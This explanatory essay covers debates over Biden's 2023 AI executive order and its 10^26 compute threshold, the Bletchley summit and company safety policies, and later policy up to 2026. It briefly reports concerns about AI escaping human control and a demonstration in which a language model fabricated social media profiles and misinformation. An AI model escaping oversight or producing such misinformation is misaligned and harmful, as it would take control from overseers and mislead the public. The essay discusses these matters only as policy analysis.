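Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wanted laws to make applications of AI safe and fair. But he thought it a mistake to base reporting requirements on the amount of computing used to train a model, because that is a poor guide to the harm someone will do with it. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, gave the example of a robot dog. Someone could train a small object-recognition program to sort people by ethnicity and mount a gun on the robot. The software would need fewer than 100 million parameters, so it would fall below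 any threshold meant for language models. Ng and Fan instead wanted strict requirements for products such as medical software and self-driving cars.

Mowshowitz replied that if a system is capable enough, its uses follow from the technology. Once a developer releases the parameters, someone will use them for everything they make possible. A government that policed only uses would have to check every request to every general-purpose model, which he considered far more intrusive than watching a few large data centres. He added that most of the order already dealt with particular uses, such as housing and health care.

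Fan's robot shows that a computing threshold is not enough by itself, and the order did not rely on one alone. Mowshowitz was right about the monitoring, at least for open-weight models, since nobody can supervise what people do with a model on their own machines. But his first point assumes that some future models will be dangerous simply because they exist, and he gave no new argument to persuade Ng, who did not expect that.

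### Do reporting rules grow?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared "death by a thousand cuts". He worried that, because Congress had not acted, agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a regulatory regime that no legislature had voted for. Qureshi said that regulations usually start out reasonable and then only tighten. His example was institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. They began as a safeguard against abuse, but many researchers now complain that they hold up harmless surveys.

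Mowshowitz conceded most of this. He wrote that the slippery slope argument is usually valid, and that rules that had expanded this way were strangling much of civilisation. But he found it absurd to conclude that a government should never even ask for a report. He argued that the critics' only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely about a technology that might kill everyone. He accepted that the requirements might grow into an unnecessary burden but did not expect them to.

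Mowshowitz's weakest reply was his reassurance that the reporting requirements would remain only that, because he hoped they would grow into stricter rules. When a critic complained that the order treated large models as guilty until proven innocent, he answered that it did not, but that he hoped the law would do so within a few years. He also wrote that the ability to interfere with AI capabilities was ultimately the point.

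One reader argued that if the requirements were likely to tighten, the best time to fight them was immediately, and that people worried about AI used the same reasoning when they refused to wait for dangerous systems to appear. Another told him that expansion was "a guarantee". A better defence would have been that stricter rules would be justified if the danger was as large as he believed. He made this argument elsewhere in the post, but it depends on the size of the danger, not the mildness of the first step.

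### Would small and open-weight developers suffer?

Ng also worried that a fixed threshold would eventually catch small companies without lawyers to handle the paperwork, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, asked whether every modified version of an open-weight model would have to pass the government's tests, and what would happen when a foreign company posted a model on Hugging Face. Another critic thought the order practically banned large open-weight models, since a developer that gives the parameters away cannot describe how it protects them.

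Mowshowitz answered that a developer could send an email explaining that its protective measure was to post the parameters on a file-sharing site. He thought the report would cost almost nothing next to the price of the computing, and that a developer unable to write one should not be trusted with a model of that size. He suggested that the original model's test should also cover versions modified with up to 1 percent of the computing used to train it. If no open-weight model above some level could pass, he thought nobody should release one.

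Commerce's later figures support his view of the compliance burden. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that the permanent rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

Mowshowitz was less convincing about the future. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold as computing became cheaper, which would have answered Ng's objection. But Mowshowitz doubted that raising it would be safe, because better methods would let developers get more capability from the same 10^26 operations. He thought the government might have to lower it instead, and small developers would have had no relief if the threshold stayed the same or fell. Open-weight developers also had good reason to fear people who thought as he did, though the order did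 little to them.

### Was the threshold too high?

Some people worried about AI wanted the order to go further. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's first post, called the reporting threshold unreasonably high. The reader argued that reporting places very little burden on developers and keeps the government informed, so it should be required well before models become dangerous. They added that many people saw a real chance that a model trained with 10^26 operations could threaten human survival within three to five years. The reader also wrote that "very few" companies were above 10^20 operations, which must be a slip, since GPT-3 had used about 3,000 times that much, but the argument does not depend on this figure.

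Mowshowitz answered that he expected quite a bad reaction if the rule had immediately affected anyone besides the major laboratories, and that the Biden administration would have been hard to persuade, though he admitted he might be wrong. In the post, he had gone further than his critic, writing that any model that passed 10^26 and improved on its predecessors would pose substantial existential risk. It is odd that he was content with a reporting rule that starts at that threshold, although companies had to report plans as well as finished models.

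The reaction was furious even though the threshold exempted practically every model in the world. A lower threshold might have made the anger worse and turned moderate critics against the order. One Midjourney employee, sceptical of AI regulation in general, was "not at all mad about the numbers". But the objectors might have opposed any number, in which case the government gave up useful information by setting the threshold so high and didn't reduce the opposition.

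### How far the reporting rules got

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024, just inside the order's 90-day limit. In September it proposed replacing this single survey with a permanent system. Companies would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then have 30 days to answer its questions. The proposal also clarified that sparse operations would not raise a cluster's official speed and that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations.

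Charlie Bullock (2024) of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the Commerce Department would have a lot of freedom in what it asked. It had to ask about certain topics, such as red-team results and security, but could add others. Bullock thought this was a sensible first step and lawful under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for securing military supplies that Biden had used as the basis for the reporting rules. Mowshowitz had responded to Biden's use of that law with a "Sigh". The leading developers asked for changes but did not oppose mandatory reports in principle. Anthropic, for instance, wanted to report twice a year instead of four times.

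Thierer and Qureshi could fairly have pointed to this proposal, in which a single survey became open-ended quarterly questioning within eight months. But the system never took effect. Biden left office before Commerce published a final version, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). A general freeze on new regulations stopped the proposed rules for developers and cloud providers. Days later, another order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

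The critics had expected the order to lead to ever-tighter regulation, but a later president revoked it. Neither they nor Mowshowitz said much in 2023 about how much easier an executive order is to undo than a statute. The journalist Matthew Yglesias came closer to anticipating this when he suggested keeping quiet about Biden's AI safety work, because publicity would lead Republicans to oppose it. One of Mowshowitz's readers had predicted that Republicans would instead complain that the order was too weak.

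### What became of 10^26

A LessWrong commenter thought in 2023 that the order's main achievement was to put terms like "model weights" and computing thresholds into official language. The commenter argued that a new fire rule for restaurants is easy to pass when the law already has a concept of a restaurant. Later events supported this view. In January 2025 the Biden administration used a computing threshold again, to limit exports of powerful models' parameters, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Like the order, that rule did not last, and Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding it, two days before companies had to start complying, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

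State laws have kept the order's computing threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. That largely addresses Ng's worry about small companies, which the federal order had left to future changes in the threshold. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Both laws require more than Biden's order did, so the threshold became a base for stricter rules, as Mowshowitz had hoped and Thierer had feared, though the rules came from legislatures.

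Nobody knows exactly how many models are above the threshold today, because the leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 above it in early 2025. Clusters have since grown far beyond 50,000 H100s, so the rule, which applied to almost nothing in 2023, would probably cover most of the strongest models of 2026.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which focuses on cybersecurity and national security and, according to Legis1, relies on voluntary arrangements. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* (2026) argues that the order's voluntary testing before release amounts to compulsory licensing, because no sensible developer would refuse. The rules for choosing which models to test are classified. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in the post, bet that they were classified to hide that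 officials had failed to agree on anything better than the 10^26 threshold.

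## The Bletchley summit, its declaration and the companies' safety policies

Biden's order could bind only companies subject to American law. Two days after he signed it, the British government hosted representatives of 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park to seek a wider agreement. They agreed on a joint declaration, and South Korea and France promised to host further summits. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, launched an AI Safety Institute and commissioned a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. A few days before the summit, leading AI companies had published their safety policies at Britain's request. Mowshowitz wrote in *On the UK Summit* that those policies had substance, whereas most of the event was diplomatic talk.

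### What the governments signed

The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it concerns AI in general. The signatories welcomed AI's benefits, listed worries such as bias and privacy, and supported help for developing countries.

The Bletchley Declaration treats frontier AI separately, a term that covers narrow systems with comparably dangerous abilities as well as general-purpose models. It names two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and loss of control ("unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"). It says the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", and its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention human extinction.

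The declaration's commitments are soft, and no government promised to pass a law or set any limit. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop safety policies in their own countries, support an international research network and keep talking. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous abilities.

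Mowshowitz went through the declaration almost paragraph by paragraph. He called the opening "highly unobjectionable" and asked whether there was any actual content, then found some in the passage on frontier AI. "Catastrophic" was weaker than "existential", he wrote, but it would have to do, and six months earlier he would have been thrilled to get this far. He thought the governments meant to set up two regimes, with each country choosing its own rules for ordinary AI and all of them cooperating on frontier AI. That reading is generous, because even in the frontier agenda the governments agreed to collaborate only "as appropriate". They also accepted that their approaches might differ, so a country could sign without changing anything.

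Mowshowitz was more disappointed by Sunak, who had previously named existential risk as a priority but left it out of his closing speech. Computer Weekly reported that Sunak had said before the summit that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk yet, though the consequences would be incredibly serious. When a reporter asked at the end of the summit when people should start losing sleep, Sunak answered that experts disagreed about the danger. Mowshowitz pointed out that disagreement is no reason to feel reassured, but he agreed with Sunak that governments should act before the experts settle the matter.

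### Why China's signature mattered

Mowshowitz was willing to call the summit a success because two more would follow. He was also very glad that China had signed. He called American and British cooperation "the lowest of low-hanging fruit" and considered China the key to any lasting agreement. He thought Russia and perhaps North Korea would eventually have to join, which would be far easier if China took part.

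Rivalry with China was also a standard argument against limits, and Tyler Cowen used it in his advice to Congress. Kanjun Qiu, who runs the AI company Imbue and attended the summit, reported that some people there wanted to keep building larger models "because opponents won't stop". Mowshowitz replied that the people saying this were themselves opponents who wouldn't stop, and asked whether they had offered to stop if others did.

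Mowshowitz was more encouraged by a joint statement from Western scientists, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. They wrote that AI might pose an existential risk within decades, which the governments at Bletchley had avoided saying. They called for mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to set red lines and be able to shut down any system that crossed them, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Mowshowitz called the statement "the real thing", but admitted he did not know how much influence the Chinese signatories had at home.

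China's participation had limits. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union backed a plan to test new models with the companies that made them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those governments, and none of the companies it lists is Chinese. Mowshowitz claimed that China's safety policies were ahead of the West's, but he was responding to Qiu, who had described them as pragmatic rules, mostly already in force, and less concerned than Western discussions with loss of control, the danger Mowshowitz feared most.

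### How the companies' policies compared

The Technology Secretary had asked for the policies in September. The request covered nine areas:

- when to hold back more capable models
- testing for dangerous abilities
- sharing information with governments and users
- security, including protection of a model's parameters
- ways for outsiders to report flaws
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks
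- monitoring for misuse
- checks on training data

The companies' answers came out on 27 October, together with a government list of 42 good practices in the same nine areas.

Accounts differ on how many companies took part. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that officials asked "several" companies for their safety policies, and it lists policies from seven. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that seven were asked. A minister's statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names the seven that replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some reviews cover only six because Inflection was a late addition.

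Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded those six. Their team of 15 gave two points for each practice a company clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure, for a maximum of 84. Mowshowitz almost certainly had these grades in mind when he wrote that "Reality does not grade on a curve". He agreed with most of the ranking but thought the team had underrated OpenAI, which he considered a clear second to Anthropic. He gave his reasons in December in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*.

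| Company | Score against the 42 practices | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | The best, with real commitments on releasing models and many IOUs |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Some good ideas, nothing binding |
| Microsoft | 75% | Left the matter to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 74% | The right principles, no firm commitments |
| Amazon | 58% | Generic corporate language |
| Meta | 48% | No intention of acting responsibly |
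| Inflection | Not graded | No content |

He was right that the scores hid a lot. OpenAI trailed DeepMind and Microsoft by about one point out of 84. Every practice counted equally, so a company got as much credit for doing some safety research, which all six did, as for meeting a practice on when to stop scaling. Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data.

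Mowshowitz ranked OpenAI partly on its record, crediting it for spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. He liked that its policy centred on catastrophic risk, but admitted that the policy did not commit OpenAI to anything. He was harshest about Meta, which would not promise to withhold a model's parameters however capable the model became.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, although he would have given every company an F. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated the top two about equal. Gray persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft, because DeepMind had at least considered that someone might use its models to make a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes. Gray doubted that the documents alone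 could settle much, and asked whether it mattered that one company capped its rewards for finding bugs at $15,000 and another at $20,000.

Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much danger each company posed, so that nobody had to rely on the company's own estimate. He also asked what governments would do if tests showed that the leading developers could not continue safely, but smaller groups were close behind them. The declaration contains no plan for this situation. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

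Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governments at the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Mowshowitz called this a huge step in the right direction. He thought that if Anthropic said so consistently, much of the anxiety about its policy would go away.

### Progress, evasion or a missed opportunity

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce that became the institute, announced that the summit had met all four of its safety goals: a consensus on risk, government testing of models, foreign partners for that testing and a date for the next summit. Mowshowitz said he would have written the same thing if he had Hogarth's job, and called the wins modest but real.

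Lennart Heim's favourable verdict is better evidence, because he had published his goals for the summit in July. He judged that the summit had met most of them, including joint statements from governments, published company policies and China's presence. But a summit can achieve goals like these without making anyone safer, and Heim hoped that regulation would follow. Mowshowitz thought the strongest result was greater awareness of the risks, though he warned that "raising awareness" is often code for doing nothing.

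Critics disagreed about how much attention the summit should give to the risk of human extinction. The campaign group ControlAI objected that the declaration and Sunak's closing speech avoided the word "extinction". More than 100 civil society groups thought the organisers had paid too much attention to that danger. In an open letter reported in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), they complained that a few corporations were helping to shape the rules while the workers most affected had been pushed aside. Britain's Trades Union Congress helped to organise the letter, and its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, told UNI Global Union that AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired. Gary Marcus also signed the letter, though he accepted that the declaration was a first step.

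The letter covered who attended better than what they discussed. Qiu described discussions of biased career advice and echo chambers. In one demonstration, a language model invented social media users for a fake university, mixed misinformation into their everyday posts and wrote code to create a thousand profiles. Qiu also praised an early speaker for calling the choice between present harms and catastrophic ones a "false debate". Mowshowitz agreed enthusiastically, because measures such as better-defended infrastructure help with both.

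### What came of it

Mowshowitz ended his post by saying that in five years people might see the summit as a turning point, or might say that nothing important had happened. He would not be surprised by either, or by something in between. This forecast allows for almost any outcome, but events in the three years since suggest which possibility is closer.

The companies' policies led to a more definite commitment in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the next summit. A LessWrong post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called this close to the best possible commitment short of everyone adopting a specific RSP. It also complained that hardly anyone checked what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. Only about half of the companies met the deadline.

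Mowshowitz had counted the promise of more summits as the main reason for optimism. The summits continued but moved away from their original purpose, safety. France held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. Mark Say notes in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI around the time of the Paris meeting.

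Bengio's report did keep to it. According to the House of Lords Library, the 2025 edition describes how people could lose control of AI gradually, by trusting it too much or letting it make decisions too fast or too complex for them to oversee. Mowshowitz had made a similar prediction in 2023, writing that if people soon lost control, it would be because they had given it up when doing so was to their advantage.

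The British institute has probably been the summit's most useful result. When Hogarth took over the taskforce in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. Mowshowitz thought Hogarth was building a strong team on government pay, but reserved judgement on whether it would achieve anything. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in funding by May 2026. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and was the only government body outside America with access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. But it cannot order a company to do anything, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

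In February 2025 the government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, insisted in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed, saying in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the cut could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. It was a further setback for the groups behind the 2023 letter. But loss of control stayed on the agenda. Ministers told Parliament that month that risks might come "from the models themselves".

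The British government returned to that danger on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Countries would agree that people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents, that independent experts must be able to check their work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's earlier warning that current safety methods have "significant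 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham's principle is much clearer on control than the Bletchley text, and the G20 includes Russia as well as China. But the principle is still a proposal. Britain has also not yet passed the binding rules for leading developers that Labour promised in 2024, as Ritchie complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that the prime minister will keep to his timetable. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027, a year before Mowshowitz's five years end.
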